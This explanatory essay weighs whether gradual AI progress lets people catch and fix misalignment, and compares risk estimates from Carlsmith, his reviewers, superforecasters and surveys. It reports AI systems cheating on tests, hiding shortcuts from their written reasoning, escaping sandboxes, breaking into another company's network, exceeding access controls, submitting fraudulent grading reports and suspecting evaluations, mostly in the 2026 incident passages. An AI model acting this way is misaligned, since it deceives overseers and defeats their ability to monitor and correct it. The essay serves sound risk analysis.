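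## Whether gradual progress lets people notice and correct misalignment

If AI improves in small steps, people should encounter misaligned systems while they can still stop them. Anyone who expects a catastrophe without a sudden jump in capability therefore has to explain why people wouldn't learn from those systems and build later ones differently.

### The case for optimism

Garfinkel expected AI systems to deceive people badly before they could deceive them well. In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, he compared them to children, who often lie even though adults often catch them, and who probably need practice to lie well. Even if systems got away with 90 per cent of their lies, he thought people would catch some once there were enough systems. If 50 systems each told one lie, and each lie independently had a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the chance of all 50 going unnoticed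 would be about 0.5 per cent.

He thought that if progress were gradual, developers could try out safety methods on crude systems and adjust them as the systems improved. They would also have AI tools for examining other AI, which people in 2019 lacked. He accepted that these advantages shrink as progress becomes more abrupt, because people have less time and fewer systems to learn from, and each new system is less like the last.

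Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made a similar case in an August 2019 interview, which AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He gave a roughly 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those most concerned about the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called this figure unusually large.

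Shah's main reason was that AI would develop gradually and researchers would fix the underlying problems instead of "hacking around" them. He gave the example of the great deal of research on fairness that followed once people noticed that AI systems could treat groups unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

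Shah found it hard to imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people. He would be very surprised if an AI caused extinction through deception before anyone had caught an earlier system attempting something similar with less at stake. He also expected more capable systems to become easier to understand, because they would come to use human concepts such as wanting and deceiving. A researcher might then find the part of a network that recognises deception.

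Shah used "slow take-off" to mean a gradual one, which might still happen quickly. AI might become twice as capable as a person, then three times, then four. If it instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70 per cent, though he had little confidence in that number. His optimism therefore depended heavily on there being no sudden jump, a premise critics had used to weaken the classic argument.

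The 90 per cent figure also leaves out some of the dangers in Christiano's account. Shah thought it still quite possible that people would gradually hand over the economy to AI and lose control of the future without any system deceiving them. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he said that nobody had a very compelling argument either that AI would be dangerous by default or that it would be safe.

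### Whether people notice early failures

Carlsmith agreed that people would probably see and correct some misaligned power-seeking in fairly weak systems. Weak systems are worse at predicting which actions will get them caught, and developers can try to provoke bad behaviour where they can contain it. He hoped these warning shots would come early, when they would be easier to control and leave more time for research.

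Events in 2026 support this part of the optimistic case. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI systems. In some, agents got around access controls or used resources that nobody had given them. These failures happened before AI was capable of taking over the world, as Garfinkel and Shah had predicted.

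OpenAI was slow to notice these incidents, however. Most happened in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In October it added four cases from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September. In two of these, the model's written reasoning had questioned whether its actions were ethical. In one of those two, the automated grader that scored the model's work did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem.

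The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a group of OpenAI models that cheated together on a test for weeks before staff noticed. The models eventually gained internet access. Staff found the escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the models got out again two days later. OpenAI shut them down only after they had broken into another AI company's network.

Garfinkel's argument about large numbers depends on somebody checking what the systems do. A million agents give people more chances to catch a lie, but also produce far more behaviour than people can read. The chances may not be independent. If 50 copies of one model tell the same kind of lie to the same automated grader, the grader may miss all 50. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is based mainly on public reports, so it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

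### Whether fixes remove the problem

Developers who notice misalignment may still fail to correct it. Carlsmith worried that they would correct a system's visible behaviour and leave its objectives unchanged. If they penalise a system for lying, it might learn to be honest or only to avoid lies that people would detect. Suppose a model tells 100 lies in a test and its developers catch 60. If they catch none after more training, the model may have become honest, or it may still be telling the 40 they missed.

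*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a similar effect at Google. In one training run, the company penalised a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who looked only at the written reasoning would have thought the training had worked much better than it had.

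This is good evidence that a fix can make misbehaviour harder to see. It doesn't show that the model was planning to deceive anyone, since penalising mentions of shortcuts can discourage them without any such plan. Google also found the mistake, and gave it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The developers could see what had happened because they could detect shortcuts without relying on the model's own account. They might not be able to do this for behaviour that is harder to check.

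Training can also reward misbehaviour directly. According to Forlini, Bengio argued in September that OpenAI's agents had probably earned rewards for successful cheating. A scoring program that doesn't detect a cheat rewards it like honest work, which makes the agent more likely to cheat that way again. If the program detects only clumsy cheats, training selects for clever ones.

Some fixes are less superficial. In Anthropic's experiments, training a model to give ethical advice improved its behaviour in situations quite unlike the training. Shah reasonably expected researchers to look for real solutions, but they also need a way to tell whether a solution is real.

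### Whether warnings become rarer

Carlsmith expected visible failures to become less common as systems became more capable, whether or not alignment had improved. A more capable system can better predict what people want to see and which attempts to gain power they will stop. People might then conclude that a lack of intelligence had caused the early failures, as they do with the accidents in Bostrom's story.

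He also gave a reason why the clumsy stage might be short even if AI improved gradually. A system that understands why more power would be useful may need only a little more understanding to see that getting caught would set it back. This directly answers Garfinkel's comparison with children, who remain bad liars for years. In 2021, nobody knew how long AI would take to get through that stage. The incidents of 2026 show that at least some models spend time in it.

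The alignment researcher Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought the most useful warnings would come from systems capable enough to do serious damage but still weak enough for people to stop. If AI passed through that narrow range of ability in a few months, people might see many small failures and then one they could not correct.

By late 2026 some models also seemed to routinely suspect that they were being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December, reports on the institute's test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in those cases is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

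How much weaker depends on how often the model also suspects a test during real tasks. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of tests but only 5 per cent of real tasks, it could behave well in nearly all the tests and still misbehave in most of the real tasks. If it also suspected a test in 90 per cent of real tasks, its suspicion would do little to help it distinguish the two. A model can also suspect a test without changing its behaviour, so the 96 per cent figure shows that the model had one of the things it would need to deceive its testers, but not that it used it.

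Developers have also relied on reading what models write while they reason. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that this revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour in its new model, Astra. Shah had hoped that more capable systems would be easier to understand. That could still happen, because he was thinking mainly of the features inside a network, which researchers can study without relying on what it writes. But one of the easiest ways to notice misalignment was becoming less useful while researchers worked on harder ones.

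### Whether developers press on

Shah thought developers had good reason to be careful because an extinction caused by AI would kill them too. He therefore rejected a comparison with the nuclear arms race, in which each side gains something from being able to destroy the other. He also doubted that there was a finishing line worth racing towards, since the leader at any moment would be only somewhat ahead.

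The argument works best when developers agree about the danger. Suppose a company values the benefits of hurrying at 1 and avoiding a catastrophe at 1,000. If it believes hurrying adds one percentage point to the risk, it expects to lose 10 and should slow down. If it believes hurrying adds 0.05 percentage points, it expects to lose only 0.5 and should go ahead. When developers disagree, the least worried is the most likely to go ahead, as Ord had noted.

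Carlsmith thought that at some point nearly all cautious developers might know that their most capable systems would seek power in some realistic circumstances, and that somebody would use such systems anyway. Others might then feel pressure to do the same. OpenAI's choices in 2026 are a milder example of continuing despite known problems. By October, Astra was the company's flagship, although OpenAI had found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour, and the company was still uncovering incidents from earlier models. A company can reasonably keep selling a flawed product while it works on the flaws, as Shah said about fairness, but this becomes more dangerous as the harm from a single failure grows.

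### The comparison with climate change

Carlsmith compared the problem to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Governments began discussing the issue at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began forming in the 1980s. Climate change was still getting worse by 2021, partly because many people and companies gain from emitting carbon while others suffer most of the harm.

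Garfinkel had used the same example, climate change, to make a more hopeful point in 2019. He agreed that people had known about it in advance and had not done enough. But he thought they were much better off than if they had woken up one day to a completely different climate, because they had at least begun to build institutions to address it. Cheaper clean energy and stronger policies have since made the worst emissions scenarios less likely, which supports his view. But that progress took decades, and AI developers may not have that long.

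An anonymous reviewer of Carlsmith's report, a software engineer on an AI research team, called the comparison misleading because many more people can emit carbon than will be able to build advanced AI. One reason to expect this is that advanced AI models require specialised chips, just as nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and few organisations have enough of these chips (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Five companies should find it easier to reach an agreement than billions of drivers and the operators of thousands of power stations, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

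The small number of developers also makes each one more important. A driver who ignores a climate agreement adds almost nothing to global warming, but one developer who ignored an AI agreement might cause a catastrophe alone. Carlsmith also expected the number of capable developers to grow unless somebody prevented it. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect that an early agreement is possible, but a weaker reason to think people will be safe without one.

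Carlsmith himself pointed out other differences. Harm from AI could be faster, more direct and easier to trace to whoever caused it, which would give people stronger reasons to act.

### How people correct technologies

Carlsmith thought that misaligned systems might cause increasingly severe failures, such as stealing money or taking control of infrastructure, and that people might still contain them. Each serious failure could lead to what he called a corrective feedback loop, in which companies would recall products and change their safety standards, governments would pass laws, and countries might reach agreements that would have seemed impossible before.

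He had historical reasons for this hope. Accidents at nuclear power stations led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, perhaps less than they should have. Fewer countries had nuclear weapons by 2021 than someone in 1950 might have predicted. People have also mostly avoided cloning humans, largely for ethical reasons.

People could fail to notice and correct misalignment even if progress were gradual. Carlsmith described the extra money or lost ability that can come with making a system safe as an "alignment tax". If a safe system costs twice as much to run, a careful company has to spend more than a careless one. The tax also puts people at a disadvantage when they use safe systems to defend against unsafe ones. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after its release and act only when some other crisis made success more likely.

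OpenAI made some corrections after the incidents of 2026. It strengthened its security, stopped models from using the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading of misbehaviour, and began to monitor all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation for misalignment. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Forlini (2026) writes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the public reports of September 2026 were the first under a new disclosure framework.

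Carlsmith and Garfinkel predicted these kinds of changes, and OpenAI made them within months. Most of them limit what a misaligned model can do or help people catch it. Better grading might also change the goals that models learn, but grading now depends partly on AI. In the most recent case on OpenAI's list, from 6 October, an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

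Outsiders depended on OpenAI to disclose its failures. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about one incident for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI had signed the European code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident did not clearly fit either category. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

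The incidents also strengthened calls for mandatory safety testing, as CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* describes. By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals, which the news site Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. None of the proposals had become law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

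### AI that speeds up AI research

Carlsmith thought corrective feedback could also fail if AI automated much of its own development, so that capability rose faster than people could respond. His 2021 argument did not assume this would happen, but by 2026 companies were trying to measure such automation. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

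Even if capability improves smoothly, with no single large step, faster research can leave people too little time to learn from one system and correct its faults before its successor arrives. Suppose people need six months to find and fix a fault. If a company builds a new generation of AI every twelve months, it can apply the fix before the next generation appears. If AI helps cut the interval to four months, the company will release a second generation with the same fault before the fix is ready.

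Anthropic's estimate doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun. It relies on ratings by the company's own models, and it measures who led the work, not how quickly AI improved. If research consisted of a fixed list of tasks, and Claude finished its 26 per cent of them instantly, the remaining 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so the whole list would get done about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger if Claude did useful work that nobody would otherwise have attempted, or smaller if researchers spent most of their time waiting for computing power.

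An explosion would also require the gains to build on one another, as in the nuclear pile comparison. A company that worked at a constant 1.35 times its earlier speed would not keep accelerating. A share that rises from 1 to 26 per cent in six months can't keep multiplying at that rate either, because it can't exceed 100 per cent.

The estimate still matters for the rebuilt arguments. They explain how people might lose control without an intelligence explosion, but the optimistic reply holds only if people can correct AI at least as fast as companies improve it. AI could also help people correct it by finding faults and testing fixes, as Garfinkel hoped. Whether correction keeps up depends on whether AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else.

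*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a way to protect some of that time. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He also proposes outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the proposal as "regulatory capture", meaning the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control.

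A waiting period helps only if people find the important faults before it ends. One of OpenAI's incidents happened on 26 June, but the company did not discover it until September. A 60-day wait starting on 26 June would have ended on 25 August, before anyone knew about the incident. OpenAI's wider monitoring should shorten such delays, unless the models learn to hide more from it.

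## Whether the rebuilt arguments yield similar estimates

The rebuilt arguments have not led people to similar estimates of the risk. Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's 2021 report published their answers, and their estimates of the chance that its conclusion is true range from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. Most of them answered the same questions about six premises, which makes it possible to find where they disagree.

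### How Carlsmith reached 5 per cent

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. He gave a 65 per cent chance that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070, and 80 per cent that they will have strong incentives to do so. He gave 40 per cent to the premise that alignment is much harder than building an unsafe system people would still want to use. For the last three premises, he gave 65 per cent to misaligned systems doing more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage, 40 per cent to people permanently losing power, and 95 per cent to this being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six figures gives:

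0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith's estimate is about 5 per cent. He would have added a percentage point or two because AI could take power even if one of the premises was false. Developers might, for instance, release an unsafe system by accident.

The speed of take-off affects this estimate, even though the argument assumes nothing about it. Carlsmith thought the world might well recover from a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, especially if take-off was slow. Someone who expected a fast take-off would have reason to raise the fifth figure above 40 per cent.

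Carlsmith treated all these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high probabilities for each premise, the result ranged from about 0.1 to 40 per cent, and his best guess varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains why. His 2021 estimates gave a 65 per cent chance that APS systems would exist and a 5 per cent chance that they would exist and cause a catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe once they exist was 5/65, or about 8 per cent. Carlsmith realised that he would be much more worried than this if he were facing machines that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion. He wasn't sure he had seen enough new evidence to justify doubling his estimate, and thought he might have been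 wrong in 2021. He did not attribute the change to expecting a faster take-off.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Carlsmith collected the reviewers' answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, adding the forecaster Eli Lifland's in 2022 and the philosopher Ben Levinstein's in 2023. An economist also reviewed the report but declined to publish the review in this form. Open Philanthropy had asked reviewers for only "a loose sense" of what they thought about each claim, so small differences between their answers mean little.

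The third column below shows the product of each reviewer's answers to the last four premises. It gives the chance of catastrophe that those answers imply if people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so.

| Reviewer | Overall estimate, by 2070 | If the first two premises are true | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00015% | Doubts instrumental convergence and a permanent loss of power |
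| Anonymous computer scientist | Under 0.001% | Answers incomplete | Wants more attention to human misuse, which might also provide warnings |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% | Expects APS systems later, and thinks training may easily prevent power-seeking |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% | Expects people to correct failures, and AI values to be only slightly wrong |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | 5% | Expects warning shots to prevent very damaging failures |
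| Wallace | 2% | Answers incomplete | Expects APS systems much later |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 8% | Is more hopeful about avoiding serious failures |
| Carlsmith | 5% | 10% | |
| Nanda | 9% | 28% | Thinks developers' biases matter as well as their incentives |
| Levinstein | 12% | 23% | Thinks people might hand AI power voluntarily |
| Lifland | 30% | 51% | Thinks it will be hard to stop every developer from releasing an unsafe system |
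| Kokotajlo | 65% | 63% | Expects APS systems around 2030 and a poor response to warnings |
| Soares | Over 77% | 81% | Expects few useful warnings and a poor response to them |

Soares's overall figure comes from a three-premise version of the argument, while the 81 per cent comes from his rough answers to the six-premise version. Kokotajlo's overall figure is higher than the 44 per cent his answers multiply to because he didn't calculate it from them.

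The reviewers disagreed about when people could build APS systems. Wallace gave a 10 per cent chance that this would be possible by 2070, and the anonymous computer scientist gave more than 99 per cent. But Wallace had the higher estimate of catastrophe. His answers imply a 21 per cent chance that people would permanently lose power if the first two premises were true, whereas the computer scientist put the chance of permanent disempowerment at far below 1 per cent even after very damaging failures.

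Little of the disagreement between Garfinkel and Kokotajlo depends on timing. The product of Kokotajlo's six answers is more than 100 times Garfinkel's. The first two premises account for a factor of about three, and the last four for a factor of about 37. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would be hard to align and whether people would stop it from taking over.

The third column has become more useful since the reviewers wrote, because the first two premises look much more likely than they did in 2021. By 2026 people were using AI agents for real work, and companies had strong incentives to improve them. Someone who became certain of both premises but kept Carlsmith's original probabilities for the other four would raise their estimate from 5 to 10 per cent without learning anything new about alignment. With Garfinkel's probabilities, the estimate would rise from 0.4 to 1.7 per cent.

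Thorstad's estimate is low mainly because he gave alignment a 0.1 per cent chance of being much harder, and permanent disempowerment a 0.5 per cent chance even after a trillion dollars' worth of damage. According to *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he now considers his overall figure "too generous" and doubts that anyone is in a position to estimate the risk well. Carlsmith points out that someone whose estimate is 0.00002 per cent should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever finding evidence that raises it to 0.2 per cent, which is a very confident prediction about what AI research will find.

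### What superforecasters thought

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. They first answered separately and then questioned one another's views and revised their answers. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which Carlsmith published in October 2023, reports their medians from that May:

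| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems do over a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% | 25% |
| People permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
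| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. Multiplying the first four answers gives similar chances of trillion-dollar damage, 14 per cent for Carlsmith and 10 per cent for the superforecasters. But multiplying the last two gives very different chances that such a disaster would end in existential catastrophe, 38 per cent for Carlsmith and only 2 per cent for the superforecasters.

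Most of this gap comes from disagreement about whether people would recover. Replacing only the superforecasters' 5 per cent on this question with Carlsmith's 40 per cent raises their product from 0.2 to 1.7 per cent. The sixth premise matters less. Replacing their 40 per cent on that premise alone with his 95 per cent raises the product to only 0.5 per cent. Carlsmith also saw less reason to defer to forecasters on this premise because it is largely a question of ethics.

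Multiplying medians can also give a misleading result. Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to two premises. The first gives 90 and 10 per cent, the second 10 and 90, and the third 20 and 20. The median for each premise is 20 per cent, and multiplying the two medians gives 4 per cent. But multiplying each forecaster's own probabilities gives 9, 9 and 4 per cent, and the median of these is 9 per cent. An effect like this could explain some of the difference between the superforecasters' 0.2 and 1 per cent.

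They also gave a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6 per cent chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2200, more than twice their estimate for 2070. Some of this difference may come from the wording, but the later date also leaves much more time for a catastrophe.

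Carlsmith lowered his confidence only somewhat after seeing these results, because the forecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how much their records on shorter-term questions should count. This seems reasonable for a question about 2070, though the same uncertainty applies to Carlsmith, who has no record on such questions either.

### Whether multiplying premises makes the risk look too small

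Soares thought the method Carlsmith used had lowered Carlsmith's estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he argues that people who want to sound reasonable tend to give each step of an argument about a 50 per cent chance. Whatever the argument is about, three such steps multiply to 12.5 per cent and six to about 1.6 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between the two. Critics call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and their standard example is the forecaster Nate Silver's early dismissal of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination.

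The problem is worst when the steps have a common cause. Suppose society is equally likely to handle AI well or badly, and each of four failures has a 20 per cent chance of happening if it handles AI well and an 80 per cent chance if it handles AI badly. Each failure then looks 50 per cent likely, and multiplying the four probabilities gives about 6 per cent. But the true chance of all four is about 21 per cent, because each failure that happens makes it more likely that society is handling AI badly. Taking this into account, the probabilities for the four steps should be 50, 68, 76 and 79 per cent. Carlsmith did ask for probabilities that assumed the earlier premises were true, but it's hard to imagine a world where several alarming things have already happened and adjust far enough.

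Lifland raised a related problem by comparing planning for AI to a board game in which players work towards a position from which they will probably win. To be safe, the world has to reach a state where nobody will release an AI that takes over. Carlsmith's premises instead encourage readers to ask whether a particular group of systems will succeed, so they can easily forget how many developers have to behave well. Readers may also avoid answers above 90 per cent because these feel overconfident, even when the number of developers justifies them.

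Soares therefore suggested listing what survival requires. For example, people might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith found this approach helpful but doubted that people needed all three, since a less competent community might still solve an easy problem.

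Carlsmith's main reply was that some predictions really do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery, then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thought a good argument should have as many steps as its subject requires, and should make any common cause a separate premise. At the least, he wrote, people have to build advanced AI, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. He had also tried a three-premise version of his argument, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent, though he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

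A participant in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) defended the method on different grounds. They argued that good forecasters often break a question into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. For example, someone who hears that two countries have had a violent clash may overestimate the chance of war unless they think about what would have to happen between the clash and a war.

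The reviews suggest that the method matters, but much less than the reviewers' opinions. Soares's estimate fell from 77 to 69 per cent when he used six premises instead of three, and Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises, multiplied together, give about two thirds of his overall estimate. Garfinkel used the same six premises as Kokotajlo and got a result a hundred times lower. The objection gives some reason to think that Carlsmith's estimate was too low, but it can't explain most of the disagreement.

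### Estimates based on other arguments

Ord's 2020 estimate of one in ten is twice Carlsmith's original figure. But Ord's estimate covers the next century, while Carlsmith's stops at 2070 and counts only catastrophes that fit his six premises. Carlsmith said a later date would raise his number, so the two may have disagreed very little.

Two surveys of people who worked on AI risk date from about the same time. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 responded (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran the other in 2021 after complaining that Carlsmith's 5 per cent was too low. According to *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, he contacted about 117 people and 44 responded. He published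 the answers in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*.

Others have surveyed people outside the field. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers in general about extremely bad outcomes several times since 2016, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the third of these surveys. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about AI to look for the sources of their disagreement. Kestin and Soares (2026) questioned people at a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky.

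| Source | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2008 | People at a conference on global catastrophes, most of whom studied other risks | Extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100 | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, first survey, 2016 | AI researchers | An extremely bad outcome from AI, with no end date | Median 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Ord himself | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | 10% |
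| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | Any existential catastrophe caused by AI | Median about 10% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI issues | Existential catastrophe because people did too little technical safety research | Median 20% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | The same 44 people | Existential catastrophe because AI did not do what the people deploying it intended | Median 30% |
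| AI Impacts, third survey | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% or more from half of them |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 22 experts and forecasters | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% from the concerned group, 0.12% from the sceptics |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | 89 people at the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded | Median 50% before the event and 70% after it |

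These figures depend heavily on who answered. Clarke and colleagues asked about any existential catastrophe from AI, including one caused by misuse, so their median should have been at least as high as Bensinger's, but it was half his lower figure. The two surveys had different respondents, and a commenter on the EA Forum copy of Bensinger's results noted that MIRI's staff gave much higher estimates than others did. Bensinger received only 44 responses, so a few more or fewer from one organisation could noticeably change his result.

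AI Impacts' larger surveys have a similar problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the third one because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the results would overstate how worried AI researchers are. The people at Harvard had chosen to attend an event about a book that predicts human extinction. Their answers suggest that the event persuaded many of them, at least for the moment, but are weak evidence of how large the risk is.

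Discussion doesn't reliably bring estimates closer together either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned experts' estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics', and neither group moved much towards the other. This makes it less likely that the two sides disagree only because they haven't heard each other's arguments.

Similar figures can also come from different arguments. Respondents at the 2008 conference gave their estimates six years before Bostrom's book, and their median matched Carlsmith's from 2021. But they were estimating the risk of extinction by 2100, while Carlsmith was estimating the risk of any permanent loss of human power by 2070, so the match doesn't show that the old and new arguments support the same level of concern.

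Clarke and colleagues came closer to comparing the arguments. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause. These included a single superintelligence taking over, as in Bostrom's account, and both of Christiano's stories from 2019. The median for each of the five scenarios they described was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for all other scenarios was 20 per cent. Respondents therefore divided the risk fairly evenly among several scenarios rather than replacing Bostrom's with one new favourite.

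### Whether dropping the sudden jump lowered estimates

Some people's estimates were lower without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Garfinkel's estimate of the risk from AI accidents fell roughly tenfold as he came to doubt the classic argument. He also rejected its account of how AI systems get their goals, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from doubts about the jump alone. Shah's estimate was about 10 per cent, but would have been about 70 per cent if he had expected a sudden jump. In the Alignment Newsletter, he applied Carlsmith's premises and got 3 per cent, which he later thought should be about 4 per cent. His estimate was a little lower than Carlsmith's mainly because he was more optimistic about possible remedies.

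Events in 2026 had a similar effect on the estimate in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*. After a series of incidents in which companies lost control of AI agents, *My P(doom)* gave developers a 30 per cent chance of identifying and stopping a rogue superintelligence in time. This was more optimistic than a year earlier, because the risks now seemed more likely to emerge continuously instead of all at once.

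Others stayed very worried without relying on an intelligence explosion. Bensinger put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 95 per cent if, when AI first matched top scientists in at least two unrelated fields, it was about as hard to understand as the systems of 2020 and nothing else had already overturned the world order. When Carlsmith asked how much it mattered whether AI sped up its own development, Soares replied that he thought it might decide whether the final period lasted three months or three years, but that people's chances depended much more on how well they had prepared before that period began.

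Soares still expected a sudden change, though. He thought an AI that understood 90 per cent of how to build a devastating weapon wouldn't achieve 90 per cent of the weapon's effect, while one that understood all of it could kill everyone. This is partly why he expected AI to spend little time in the range where its failures would be serious but survivable.

Nobody can measure the overall effect of dropping the jump, because Bostrom gave no probabilities for the steps of his argument in *Superintelligence*. Even if he had, someone's estimate could stay almost the same while their reasons changed. Suppose a reader in 2014 put the chance of a jump at 30 per cent and the chance of catastrophe after a jump at 50 per cent, and saw no danger otherwise, for a total risk of 15 per cent. By 2021 the same reader might put the chance of a jump at only 10 per cent, still with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe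 after it, but also see a 10 per cent risk if progress was gradual. The total would then be 14 per cent, with 5 points from a jump and 9 from gradual progress.

Later estimates also reflect how quickly AI has improved, which makes them hard to compare with earlier ones. Forbes Australia reported that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He was worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He had written about these concerns in 2019, and they don't require a sudden jump. He saw a high risk even though he had put the chance of the most abrupt take-offs below 10 per cent in 2021. But he gave no number, and "high" could reasonably mean anything from 10 per cent to well over half.
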